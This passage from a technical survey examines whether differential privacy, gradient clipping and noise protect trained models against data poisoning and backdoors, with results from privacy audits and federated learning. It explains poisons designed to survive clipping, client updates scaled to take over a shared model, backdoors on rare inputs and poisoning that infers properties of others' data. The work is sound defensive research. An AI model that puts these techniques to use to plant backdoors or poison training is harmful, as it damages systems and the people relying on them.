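An attack that poisons a small percentage of the whole dataset can also poison a large share of one class. In CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, 1% of the images is a tenth of one class. In a dataset with a thousand equal classes, 0.1% is as many images as a whole class contains. An attacker who needs the trigger to work on only one class might therefore succeed by poisoning a much smaller share of the dataset than these tests suggest.

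Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisons constant while enlarging the dataset in ordinary training, but none of the studies did this with private training. The poisoned fraction may matter more under DP-SGD than in ordinary training. With unchanged training settings, the number of poisons that the noise can hide grows as √N, as in the formula for certified counts. If noise is what stops the trigger, 250 poisoned documents should become less effective as the corpus grows, which would favour private pretraining. This prediction assumes that the attacker ignores the defence, as all the backdoor attackers in these tests did. A trigger designed with clipping in mind could work with fewer poisons.

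## Does the protection come from the clipping, the noise or the privacy guarantee?

Clipping appears to provide most of the protection against a single poisoned example. When several poisoned examples push the model in the same direction, clipping alone often fails and the noise matters more. The privacy guarantee follows mathematically from the clipping, the noise and the random sampling, so it adds no protection of its own. In experiments, a stronger guarantee (a smaller ε) often does not come with better protection.

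### The case against differential privacy as the defence

Oprea and Jagielski argue that private training resists poisoning when it includes a robust step such as clipping, and that differential privacy is not itself a defence. They define two measures that compare a defended model with an ordinary one.

The first is vulnerability. Let a be an ordinary model's loss on the target after clean training, b its loss after training on poisoned data, and d the defended model's loss after training on the same poisoned data. Then

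vulnerability = (d − a)/(b − a).

Vulnerability is 0 if the defence undoes the attack and 1 if it changes nothing. A value above 1 means the target is worse off than with no defence. The second measure, friendly fire, is the probability that the defence itself raises the loss on an input by more than a threshold T.

Their attack replaces five training examples with mislabelled copies of the target. They trained private logistic regression with objective perturbation, which becomes ordinary logistic regression as ε grows, so any difference between the two models comes from privacy. Besides MNIST's 3s and 5s, they used the synthetic points of Ma and colleagues, rescaled to lie on a circle. The table gives medians over the targets, with friendly fire measured on clean data at T = 0.1.

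| Data | ε | Vulnerability | Friendly fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.5 | 4.32 | 31% |
| Synthetic | 1 | 2.00 | 11% |
| Synthetic | 2 | 1.16 | 3% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 27.28 | 37% |
| MNIST | 1 | 16.52 | 28% |
| MNIST | 2 | 9.23 | 19% |

Private training left the typical target worse off at every ε, and more so with stronger privacy, but the figures don't show that poison moves a private model further than an ordinary one. MNIST has about 11,500 training images of 3s and 5s, so five bad copies hardly affect an ordinary model, and b − a is small. Suppose the poison raises the ordinary model's loss from 0.02 to 0.04 and the private model's from 0.40 to 0.42. Both losses rise by 0.02, but the vulnerability is (0.42 − 0.02)/0.02 = 20 because it also counts the private model's higher loss without poison. The friendly fire column suggests that something like this happened. At ε = 0.5, the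 median MNIST target had a 37% chance of a loss more than 0.1 above the ordinary model's, even with no poison in the data.

The same example shows why the results do not contradict the group privacy bound. The bound limits the rise in the private model's loss from 0.40 to 0.42, whereas vulnerability is measured by comparing 0.42 with the losses of an ordinary model. Oprea and Jagielski consider the bound more useful to someone who has to train privately anyway, perhaps because of regulation, and wants to know how robust the model will be.

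For each target, they also measured how much one poisoned example raised an ordinary model's loss, and how many of 250 private models classified the target correctly. The correlation was −0.96 on the synthetic data and −0.83 on MNIST, where they put the poisoning effect on a logarithmic scale. Private models therefore did worst on the inputs that are easiest to poison, which a defender would most want to protect. A likely reason is that these inputs lie close to the boundary between the classes, where a small disturbance can change the answer. This comparison still doesn't measure how a private model responds to poison.

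### Clipping without noise

Next, Oprea and Jagielski trained logistic regression on MNIST with clipping but no noise. They attacked 20 targets and ran each setting 25 times.

| Clipping norm C | Accuracy | Vulnerability, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 1.09 | 5.67 | 21.06 |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 0.01 | 1.95 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2.08 |
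| 0.4 | 95.3% | −0.57 | 0.94 | 3.50 |

A negative value means that the target's loss was lower than in an ordinary model trained on clean data. Clipping beat ordinary training for 45% of targets at C = 0.1, 60% at C = 0.2 and 50% at C = 0.4. The best result, 60%, is 12 of 20 targets, and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. Clipping did much less harm than objective perturbation, but this experiment is only weak evidence that clipping is better than no defence.

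The comparison between the two methods is also imperfect because their vulnerability scores have different baselines. The ordinary model was 95.7% accurate in the clipping experiment, compared with essentially 100% in the objective perturbation experiment.

Logistic regression illustrates how clipping can help. If every input has length 1, as it did here, the length of an example's gradient is roughly the gap between the model's predicted probability and the label. When the model confidently predicts the opposite of a mislabelled copy's label, that copy's gradient has a length close to 1, while a well-fitted clean example's gradient might have a length of 0.05. Clipping at C = 0.1 shrinks the mislabelled copy's gradient about tenfold and leaves the clean example's unchanged.

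Even with clipping, the mislabelled copy contributes a gradient of size 0.1 every time it appears, however strongly the rest of the data contradicts it. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) studied this limitation in *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*. According to *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022), they found that clipping alone does not mitigate label noise, at least in neural networks. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) explains that on a linear model, clipping changes the loss in a way that still lets outliers influence training. Menon and colleagues recommend clipping the gradient with respect to the predicted probability instead. This makes the loss nearly flat for badly misfitted examples, so they have almost no influence on training.

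Tests with a single poisoned example give clipping stronger support. Hong and colleagues ran their feature-collision attack against clipping alone before adding noise.

| Dataset | Attack success, clipping alone | Accuracy lost | Attack success, clipping and noise | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 9.3% (C = 0.1) | under 10% | 9.0% (C = 4, σ = 0.01) | under 10% |
| FashionMNIST | 1.3% (C = 1) | 4% | 0% (C = 2, σ = 0.8) | under 10% |
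| CIFAR-10 | 21.0% (C = 0.1) | 48% | 21.2% (C = 0.1, σ = 0.4) | 15% |

Under ordinary training, the attack succeeded against about half the targets on Purchase-100 and CIFAR-10, so clipping alone accounts for nearly all of the protection there. Only the CIFAR-10 row keeps C constant, and there the noise made no difference to the attack. The noise did recover much of the lost accuracy, an odd result that Hong and colleagues do not explain.

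Clipping alone has also stopped some backdoors, including the four-pixel trigger of Du and colleagues and the trigger phrase that Xu and colleagues added to film reviews and encyclopedia entries. Jagielski, Jonathan Ullman and Oprea had already observed in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) that many poisoning attacks do much worse under clipping, although clipping by itself provides no formal privacy. These results support Jagielski and Oprea's claim that a model can resist poisoning without a privacy guarantee.

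### What the noise adds

The noise matters more when several poisons work together. In the multi-poison attack on Purchase-100, only noise brought the success rate down.

Geiping and colleagues came closest to a noise-only experiment when they tested gradient matching. Heavy noise stopped the attack, although nothing limited the influence of individual poisons. They varied only the noise because they understood Hong and colleagues to have found that noise was the key factor. Oprea and Jagielski suggest that Hong and colleagues' results may come from clipping. The clipping explanation fits the evidence for one poison, and the noise explanation fits the evidence for several.

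*SparseFed* (2021) reports a similar pattern in federated learning. Adding noise to strict clipping mostly stopped an attack, but it lowered test accuracy by 20%, and the settings gave no differential privacy. Noise can therefore add protection beyond clipping even without a useful privacy guarantee.

Protection can also change while ε stays the same. Razmi and colleagues fixed the noise multiplier at 5.6 and varied the clipping norm C, which does not enter the calculation of ε. As C increased, accuracy and attack success changed substantially, and not always in the same direction. With C fixed at 1.2, more noise generally lowered both. They did not report a run with clipping and no noise, so their tests cannot completely separate the effects of clipping and noise. But their best defence overall was PATE without noise, which has no privacy guarantee.

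### Could the model simply be undertrained?

Clipping shortens the steps of gradient descent. If the clipping threshold C is a tenth of the typical gradient length, each step is about a tenth as long, and a model trained for the same number of passes may learn less. Noise also slows learning, because it repeatedly pushes the parameters in random directions. A model that has learned less from the clean data may also have learned less from the poisoned data. If so, a defender could get the same protection by lowering the learning rate or stopping training early.

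To rule out undertraining as the cause, researchers would have to weaken ordinary training until the model was only as accurate as the private one, then compare attack success. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Oprea and Jagielski report such a test. Undertraining is a plausible explanation for the protection in some of their experiments. For example, the clipped CIFAR-10 model in the table above lost almost half its accuracy, so it had learned much less than the ordinary one.

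Undertraining can also hurt the target. A poisoned example has the least influence at C = 0.05, the tightest clipping that Oprea and Jagielski tried. Yet more than three quarters of the targets were worse off at that setting than with ordinary training, probably because the model had not learned to classify them well.

Other results are harder to explain this way. Du and colleagues' private training and Xu and colleagues' tight clipping on DBPedia both removed backdoors with little loss of accuracy, so those models had learned almost everything in the clean data. They might still have stopped training too early to learn the trigger, if models learn rare patterns last. But when Yang and colleagues extended DP-SGD from 40 passes to 200, gradient matching attacks still failed, even though the model became much more accurate.

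Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*, tested the slower-training explanation directly, though with an unusual method. Zeroth-order optimization evaluates the loss at two nearby settings of the parameters and uses the difference to estimate which way to move, without computing gradients. The researchers clipped each example's estimate, added no privacy noise, and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on four classification tasks.

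They found three signs that clipping leads to a different solution, not just to an earlier point on the same path.

1. On SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the clipped model was more accurate than the unclipped one but had a higher training loss, 0.70 compared with 0.45.
2. Combining the outputs of a clipped and an unclipped model gave better accuracy than either alone. Combining two clipped models that differed only in C and learning rate gave no improvement.
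3. Where the ordinary gradients cancel out and training would stop, the clipped ones generally do not cancel, because clipping shortens some more than others. Training therefore moves on to a different point.

Clipping also helped against false labels. With 30% of the training labels randomly changed, the clipped model was 73.7% accurate and the unclipped one 68.1%. The advantage disappeared once about half the labels were false. The mislabelled examples were clipped much more often than the others, which supports the idea that clipping reduces the weight of examples that are hard to fit.

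Gollapudi and colleagues' results on false labels may not carry over to DP-SGD, because they tested false labels only with zeroth-order training. When they used ordinary gradients on the original SNLI data, per-example clipping raised the best accuracy only from 87.8% to 88.2%, in one run per setting. The false labels were also random, and random errors are easier to resist than poisons designed to work together.

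### A proof without privacy

Clipping can also provide a mathematical guarantee without added noise. Jiang, Bai and Li (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, consider an attacker who sees the gradient at each of T training steps and may replace up to q of them with any vector. The algorithm clips each gradient and steadily lowers the learning rate. If the natural variation in the gradients has finite variance, the attack adds two terms to the bound on the final model's excess loss, one proportional to q/T and the other to √(q/T). They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a term proportional to √(q/T).

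As the number of poisoned examples grows, this bound worsens much more slowly than the group privacy guarantee, which weakens exponentially. If the attacker replaces a fixed fraction of the gradients, the bound does not grow with the length of training. The bound does not require added randomness, so clipping can provably limit an attack even when ε is infinite.

The theorem has several limitations as a defence for neural networks.

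- It requires a convex loss, which has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. Neural networks do not have one.
- The defender has to know q in advance to set the clipping norm and learning rate.
- The constants are large. The first term alone is 1,024·LR²·q/T, where L measures how sharply the loss curves and R limits the starting point's distance from the best solution. The starting loss is at most LR²/2 above the minimum, so the bound promises an improvement on this only if the attacker replaces fewer than one gradient in 2,048.
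- One poisoned example can affect a whole batch. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images and batches of 128, about 72% of the batches contain at least one.

The theorem also limits the average loss, so it is mainly relevant to indiscriminate poisoning. An attacker who wants one photograph misclassified can succeed while leaving the average loss almost unchanged.

### What remains unexplained

Hong and colleagues found that starting from a privately trained model also made attacks with several poisons harder, even when the retraining was ordinary. On Purchase-100, the attack always succeeded after ordinary retraining, but it needed an average of 3.47 poisons when the starting model was private and 1.79 when it was not. Retraining an ordinary model privately raised the average only to 2.47, though it also cut the success rate to 62%.

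Hong and colleagues suggested greater confidence near the boundary between classes as the explanation. Gollapudi and colleagues observed something similar, although one would expect an undertrained model to be less confident. Their clipped models made most predictions with more than 90% confidence. On SNLI, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13.7 percentage points for one clipped model and 2.1 for the unclipped one. No one has tested whether such confidence makes a model harder to poison.

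Oprea and Jagielski also acknowledge evidence that does not fit their thesis. Du and colleagues found that private training helped against backdoors, and Sun and colleagues found that in federated learning, adding noise to clipping gave more protection than clipping alone. Oprea and Jagielski note that Du and colleagues used much larger models, and suggest that private training may affect neural networks differently from linear models. Their own experiments covered only logistic regression and one attack.

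A clearer answer would require an experiment that none of the studies above ran. Researchers would train the same network with clipping, with noise, with both and with neither, at matched accuracy on clean data. They would then compare each version's loss on the target with and without the poison. This would separate the effect of the attack from the harm done by the defence, whereas the vulnerability measure combines the two.

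## What can an attacker achieve who knows the defence?

Most of the attackers in the previous three sections ignored the defence, so a low success rate shows only that one attack fails. An attacker who knows the defence can look for poisons that it handles badly, so tests with fixed attacks tend to overstate how well a defence works when it has no proven guarantee.

The group privacy bound holds even against an attacker who knows the algorithm and the data, so studying the defence cannot help an attacker exceed it. But at common values of ε, the bound gives a meaningful guarantee for only a few poisoned examples, while DP-SGD has stopped attacks that used dozens. Testing DP-SGD against stronger attacks can show how much of that difference is real protection.

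### Poisons that keep their effect under clipping

In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) explained that existing attacks fail under clipping because they rely on large gradients. These attacks shift the model in a more or less arbitrary direction. The shift must be large to stand out from the variation in the clean gradients, but clipping limits how much each example can contribute to it.

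One attack pushes the model in a direction in which the clean data vary very little. Suppose the clean contribution to an update varies by about 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another. A shift of 1 is small compared with the variation in the first direction, but ten times the variation in the second. The attacker therefore doesn't need large gradients, and clipping weakens the attack only slightly. The noise in DP-SGD hinders the attack more than clipping does, because it is equally strong in every direction.

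To succeed, the attack only has to change the model enough for someone to tell from its output whether the training data was poisoned.

### Running group privacy backwards

When δ is negligible, k poisoned examples can multiply an outcome's probability by at most e^(kε). An experiment that measures this factor therefore gives a lower limit on ε, which is the factor's natural logarithm divided by k. Researchers call this kind of measurement privacy auditing, and Jagielski and colleagues have carried it out.

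1. Train many models on clean data and equally many on the same data with k poisoned examples.
2. Choose an outcome, such as a score on the poisoned example above some threshold. Use separate models to pick the threshold.
3. Count how often the outcome occurs in each group, and calculate confidence limits for both probabilities.
4. Divide the lower limit for one group by the upper limit for the other, take the logarithm and divide by k.

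Suppose an auditor trains 500 models of each kind with k = 4, and the outcome occurs in 20 of the clean models (4%) and 200 of the poisoned ones (40%). The observed factor of 10 would give ε ≥ ln(10)/4, or 0.58, but some of that difference could be due to chance. With 99% confidence, the clean probability is at most 6.8% and the poisoned one at least 34.4%, so the true factor is at least about 5 and ε is at least 0.40. A developer's claim of ε = 0.3 would therefore be false, while for a claim of ε = 4 the audit would show only that the true value lies between 0.40 and 4.

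The number of models limits how large a lower bound on ε an audit can prove. If all 500 poisoned models and none of the 500 clean ones produce the outcome, the confidence limits are 98.9% and about 1.1%, which proves ε ≥ 4.54 for k = 1 but only ε ≥ 1.14 for k = 4.

### How the attack compared with ordinary backdoors

Jagielski and colleagues tested the clipping-aware attack on two classes of FashionMNIST, two classes of CIFAR-10 and a sample of Purchase-100. On the image datasets, they compared it with an ordinary backdoor, a white square in the corner of the image. On FashionMNIST, the ordinary backdoor never gave a lower bound on ε above 0.11, even with clipping alone. The clipping-aware attack gave lower bounds 3.84 times as high on average. On CIFAR-10, where they retrained only the last part of a pretrained model, only the clipping-aware attack gave bounds above zero. No ordinary backdoor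 was available for Purchase-100, so they compared the attack with membership inference, which guesses from a model's loss whether an example was in the training data. At ε = 4, the clipping-aware attack gave a lower bound of 0.46, and membership inference gave 0.04.

They tried k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 poisoned examples and reported only the best result. More poisoned examples are easier to detect, but dividing by k reduces the lower bound. The table gives the lower bounds for small neural networks with C = 1.

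| Provable ε | FashionMNIST, fixed starting weights | FashionMNIST, random starting weights | Purchase-100, random starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| None (clipping only) | 4.54 | 0.42 | 3.08 |

Random starting weights hid much of the poison's effect on FashionMNIST. With random weights, a smaller clipping norm usually hid more of it. Privacy accounting ignores both effects, because its guarantee holds for any starting weights and any clipping norm. A developer who fine-tunes a public model may lose some of this extra protection, because the attacker knows the starting weights.

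With fixed starting weights, the provable ε was still roughly four to eight times the measured one. Part of that gap comes from how the audit calculates ε. If training satisfied Gaussian DP with μ = 0.27 (ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵) and eight poisons exploited it perfectly, an audit with 500 models of each kind would still give an ε of only about 0.33. At such a small δ, ε depends on outcomes too rare to show up in 500 models.

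*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) removed most of this problem by fitting the whole trade-off curve instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. For a Gaussian mechanism, the new method came close to the true ε with 1,000 observations, whereas the older calculation needed 100 million. In one test on CIFAR-10 with a provable ε of 4, the older calculation gave 1.37 and the new one gave 3.40.

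### Supplying data and setting gradients

The proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who can choose a gradient directly at every step and see every intermediate model. This attacker is much stronger than one who can only add examples to a dataset. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) measured how much these extra powers help by auditing DP-SGD with six increasingly capable attackers.

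The weakest attacker only tried to tell from the finished model's loss whether an ordinary CIFAR-10 image had been in the training data, which gave a lower bound on ε of 0.31 where the provable ε was 4. Specially designed examples leaked more. On purchase records with a provable ε of 2, seeing every intermediate model added little by itself, and a designed example gave a lower bound of 0.25. The bound rose to 0.37 when the attacker could also replace the example at each step.

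The strongest attacker reached 3.6 at ε = 4, close to the maximum. This attacker set gradients directly and chose the rest of the dataset so that the starting model already fitted it perfectly. The researchers set the learning rate to zero to stop noise from changing the model and giving the other examples nonzero gradients. Nobody would train a useful model this way, but the result shows that the analysis of DP-SGD cannot improve much without new assumptions about the attacker.

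With their better statistics, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues came close to the bound on ordinary datasets too, provided that the attacker could set gradients and see every update. An attacker who could insert only images, but could design a new one at each step, did almost as well on a large network for ε below 10. On a smaller network, the gap between the two attackers was wide. This test used only the first 250 of 2,500 steps because planted images were harder to detect later in training.

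Someone who poisons a dataset has neither power. The next table compares this attacker with stronger ones on CIFAR-10. The middle row comes from *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024), in which the attacker chooses the model's starting weights. The other rows come from Nasr, Hayes and colleagues.

| What the attacker chooses | What the auditor sees | Provable ε | Lower bound on ε |
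|---|---|---|---|
| One image, before training | Final model's output | 8 | about 1.6 |
| One image and the starting weights | Final model's output | 10 | 4.96 |
| A gradient at each step | Every update | 8 | 5.80 or 7.09, depending on the statistical method |

The middle row matters to developers who fine-tune a stranger's published model, since the stranger may also have poisoned the fine-tuning data. With only 1,000 training records, the bound in that row rose to 6.95. The last row is closer to federated learning, where clients send updates instead of examples.

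The same methods can expose faulty defences. Nasr and colleagues audited a program with a stated ε of 1.27 that clipped the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient, and found that its true ε was above 35.

### How much of the bound's pessimism comes from the stronger attacker?

For a single image planted in advance, the provable ε of 8 is five times the measured 1.6. The powers this attacker lacks can therefore account for at most a fivefold overstatement in that test. They may account for less, because a better image might leak more and because the audit loses some precision when training samples its batches at random.

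Reducing ε fivefold would add little to the certificates. With a 99% majority and Gaussian accounting, they cover one changed example at ε = 8 and would cover five at ε = 1.6. In the experiment by Waheed and colleagues, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 almost entirely stopped a backdoor with 67 poisoned sentences, so something other than a smaller ε must explain most of the gap between the one example certified and the 67 sentences.

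One likely cause is that an auditor succeeds if the poison leaves any detectable trace, such as a slightly lower loss on one odd image, while an attacker needs the model to give a particular wrong answer. Nasr and colleagues audited clipping without noise by training 1,000 models with a blank or mislabelled image and 1,000 without it. At C = 0.1 the lower bound on ε was 23.4, so clipping alone left the image easy to detect. But Hong and colleagues found that clipping at the same C more than halved the success of single-poison attacks on CIFAR-10.

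Some of the apparent protection probably also arose because the backdoor attacker did not adapt to the defence, and an attacker who did adapt could remove that part. Jagielski and colleagues showed that poisons designed for clipping have a more detectable effect on the model, but they did not show how many of these poisons a harmful backdoor would need.

Recent audits have not settled how much a data-only attacker can achieve. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that audits from 2024 and 2025 came close to the provable ε when the auditor could see only the final model. The 2024 audit, by Annamalai and De Cristofaro, needs hostile starting weights, which a data-only attacker cannot set.

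Training hundreds of models takes too much computation for large networks, so some auditors plant many test examples, called canaries, in a single training run. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) explains that a single run can provide enough statistical evidence for a meaningful lower bound. Such audits can still be imprecise. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports lower bounds close to zero for CIFAR-10 models trained at ε = 1, with large differences between runs at all privacy levels. A result near zero may mean the model is very private or the audit is weak.

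*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter language model with clipping and very little noise, which gave a weak privacy guarantee of about μ = 572. Canaries that appeared once in the data still left a detectable trace.

Modi and colleagues also propose a defence that scores each example during training with the current private model and filters out apparent outliers. Older filters against poisoning fail when less than about 1% of the data is poisoned, but this one can remove a single canary. It brought the audited ε close to zero in many tests with little loss of accuracy, and it provably leaves the formal guarantee unchanged. It also lowered the audited ε for canaries that the researchers designed to get past it. However, they warn that a low audited ε does not guarantee safety against other attacks, and there is again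 no proof that the defence stops a poisoner who knows about it.

### Poisoning to learn about the training data

Some attackers want to learn about the training data rather than make the model give wrong answers. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) showed that an attacker who adds poisoned records can use the trained model to infer overall properties of everyone else's data. Differential privacy was not designed to prevent this.

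Suppose several companies pool their emails to train a spam filter, and one of them wants to know how many of the others' emails have a negative tone. It contributes negative emails that are all labelled "spam". These poisoned emails strongly affect what the filter learns about negative emails if such emails are rare in the clean data, but if they are common, the clean ones dilute the effect.

The difference shows in borderline cases. Suppose a negative email would have a 40% chance of being spam according to the clean data, and the poisons make up 10% of the training set. If 30% of the clean emails are negative, the chance in the combined data rises to 56%, and an accurate filter labels the email spam. If 70% are negative, the chance rises only to 48%, and the filter labels it not spam. The attacker can learn which percentage is right by querying the finished filter and seeing only its labels.

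Chase and colleagues tested this with US census records, using models that predicted whether someone had a high income. With 1,000 training records, the attacker tried to tell whether 40% or 60% of the people were women. Poisoning 3% of the records raised the attacker's accuracy from 61% to 99%. The attack also worked for a random yes-or-no feature unrelated to income, where poisoning 5% of the records raised accuracy from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100%.

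Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, but changing the share of women from 40% to 60% means changing almost 200 of the 1,000 records. For a group that large, the guarantee is too weak to be useful at ordinary values of ε. Chase and colleagues prove that, if there are enough borderline cases, the attack works against any learner whose accuracy is close enough to the best possible on both clean and poisoned data. They therefore believe that differential privacy could stop the attack only by making the model less accurate. In their experiments, the attack worked better as the training set grew, because the models came closer to the best possible accuracy.

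## What changes in federated learning?

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. Google's phone keyboard and Apple's Siri use it. In each round of the standard algorithm, federated averaging, a server sends the current model to a sample of clients. Each client trains the model on its own data for several steps and returns the change in the parameters, called its update. The server then adds the average of the updates to the model.

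An attacker who compromises clients has more power than one who only supplies data. The server never sees the training examples, and a compromised client can return any update, whether or not training could have produced it. Clipping each example's gradient does not stop an attacker who writes the update directly, so defenders limit each client's total influence instead.

### Clipping whole updates

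*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker can exploit the averaging. If 30 clients with equally large datasets join a round, the server divides each update by 30. A malicious client that multiplies its update by 30 cancels the division and can replace the shared model with its own. This works best late in training, when the honest clients' updates are small.

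The server can respond by scaling down any update longer than S to length S. A single client then moves the average by at most S/30, however much it scales up its update. To provide differential privacy as well, the server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σS to the sum before averaging, as in DP-SGD but with clients in place of examples. The guarantee is user-level, meaning neighbouring datasets differ in all of one client's data, so k in the group privacy bound counts malicious clients.

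Clipping is harder with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each client then has to prove that its update is short enough without revealing it. In 2019, Sun and colleagues wrote that researchers were actively looking for efficient ways to do this.

### Who adds the noise

In central differential privacy, the server adds the noise, so clients have to trust it with their individual updates. In local differential privacy, each client randomizes its own message before sending it. Under the strict definition, any given message must be almost equally likely whatever data the client holds. Papers on federated learning also use "local" for a weaker arrangement in which each client runs DP-SGD on its own data, which protects single examples.

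| Arrangement | Who adds noise | What it protects | Does it limit a malicious client? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, user-level | Server | All of one client's data | Yes, because the server clips every update |
| DP-SGD on each client | Clients | One example | Only if the client runs DP-SGD as instructed |
| Strict local DP | Clients | All of one client's data | No, the client can choose its message freely |

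In the second arrangement, a certificate against poisoned examples holds only if the attacker's device runs the training program as specified. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, consider this realistic because clients often run a fixed program, so an attacker may control the data on a phone but not the training code. An attacker who controls the whole device can ignore the program, and the guarantee then does not cover the attack.

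### Clipping with a little noise

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person and 30 clients per round. The attackers wanted the model to classify 7s by 30 chosen writers as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labeled 7s by the same writers, which made the attack harder than in earlier studies.

The backdoor's success depended heavily on the share of malicious clients. It worked with one malicious client in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of all users, but became less successful once fewer than 1% of users were malicious. Attacks that covered more writers were also harder, partly because more honest clients held data that contradicted the backdoor.

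The researchers then assumed that the attacker knew the clipping threshold and trained its update to stay under it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a threshold of 5 did not stop it. Combining the threshold of 5 with a little Gaussian noise weakened the attack further, again with little effect on accuracy.

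Sun and colleagues call this combination "weak" differential privacy because they chose the noise to limit attacks rather than to protect data. They give the size of the noise as 0.025, but call this a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another. If it is the standard deviation of the noise on the average, a client whose update is at the clipping threshold of 5 can move the average of 30 updates by 5/30, or 0.17, which is nearly seven times that standard deviation. Noise of that size does little to hide one client's participation, and an attacker present in every round gets hundreds of attempts.

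Researchers still test defences of this kind as "differential privacy". *DOPA* (2025), a paper on backdoors planted by a single client, lists a "DP" defence with a clipping threshold of 1 and noise of 0.0015. Even if the server added that noise to the average, it would need about 670 clients per round to reach a noise multiplier of 1. An attack that defeats such a defence has not been tested against noise large enough for a useful privacy guarantee.

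An earlier paper, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), reported less encouraging results for user-level clipping and noise. A backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a single round (50 out of 1,000). Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. The attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise, as expected, because it depends on a large update.

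### Backdoors on rare inputs

Some backdoors don't need large updates. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) chose inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that hardly any clients have in their data. They tried to make an image classifier label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a text classifier label positive tweets about a particular film director as negative.

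Few honest clients have examples that contradict such a backdoor, so their updates do little to undo it. The attacker can keep its updates small and still make progress over many rounds. Clipping cannot distinguish these updates from those of an honest client with unusual data.

Wang and colleagues report that these attacks worked on images, handwriting and text when 0.5% to 1% of users were malicious, and that they survived clipping, weak differential privacy and two filters that discard outlying updates. They do not claim that the attacks would survive every defence. More aggressive filtering also removes honest clients with unusual data, such as people whose handwriting or language is rare in the training set.

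These results suggest that a threshold that works on common inputs may fail on rare ones. They are consistent with the results of Sun and colleagues, whose attackers had to overcome correct examples held by honest clients. A backdoor on rare inputs affects fewer people, but it may affect the same small group every time.

### Central and local noise compared

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) gives the most detailed comparison. "Local" here means DP-SGD on each client. In the paper's first experiment, 2,400 clients held 100 handwritten digits each, and 1% of them took part in each round, always including one attacker. The attacker turned one corner pixel white and labelled the image "0". The table shows the results after 300 rounds.

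| Defence | Backdoor success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping at 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 5 with weak noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Local DP, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local DP, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% (the paper gives both) |
| Central DP, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central DP, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both kinds of differential privacy stop backdoors better than clipping or weak noise. The table supports this only for the looser clipping threshold. Against the backdoor, clipping at 3 was within one percentage point of central DP at ε = 3, and the model was about 12 points more accurate. Someone who only wants to stop this backdoor would therefore choose the tighter clipping, but central DP also protects the clients' privacy.

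Noise had a larger effect on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Clipping alone reduced backdoor success from 90% to 26%, and adding weak noise reduced it further to 14%. Central DP at ε = 2.8 reduced backdoor success to 8%, but the model's accuracy was 78%, compared with 84% for the undefended model under attack.

On text, the protection was weaker or reduced accuracy more. The researchers trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit comments and planted three false completions about London. Without a defence, these appeared about 80% of the time. Central DP at ε = 1.2 only reduced this to between 39% and 50%, while accuracy fell from about 20% to 16%. When the task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, central DP at ε = 2.2 cut the backdoor's success from 95% to 15%, but accuracy fell from 80% to 55%, which is hardly better than guessing.

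The group privacy bound cannot explain these results. If the server selects each client with 1% probability per round, a client takes part in about three of 300 rounds. Having an attacker in every round therefore corresponds to about 100 malicious clients out of 2,400, far more than a guarantee with ε = 3 can cover.

A second experiment varied the number of attackers among 100 clients who all took part in every round. With ten attackers, central DP at ε = 3 reduced backdoor success on the digits from 67% to 20%, and accuracy from 98% to 82%. With 30 attackers who all complied with local DP, backdoor success fell from 97% to 35% and accuracy from 96% to 70%. With 50 attackers, clipping reduced backdoor success from 98% to 47%, and weak noise reduced it to 42%. No defence removed the backdoor in these tests, although it is unclear what the correct behaviour would be when half the clients are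 attackers.

### Why local noise can help the attacker

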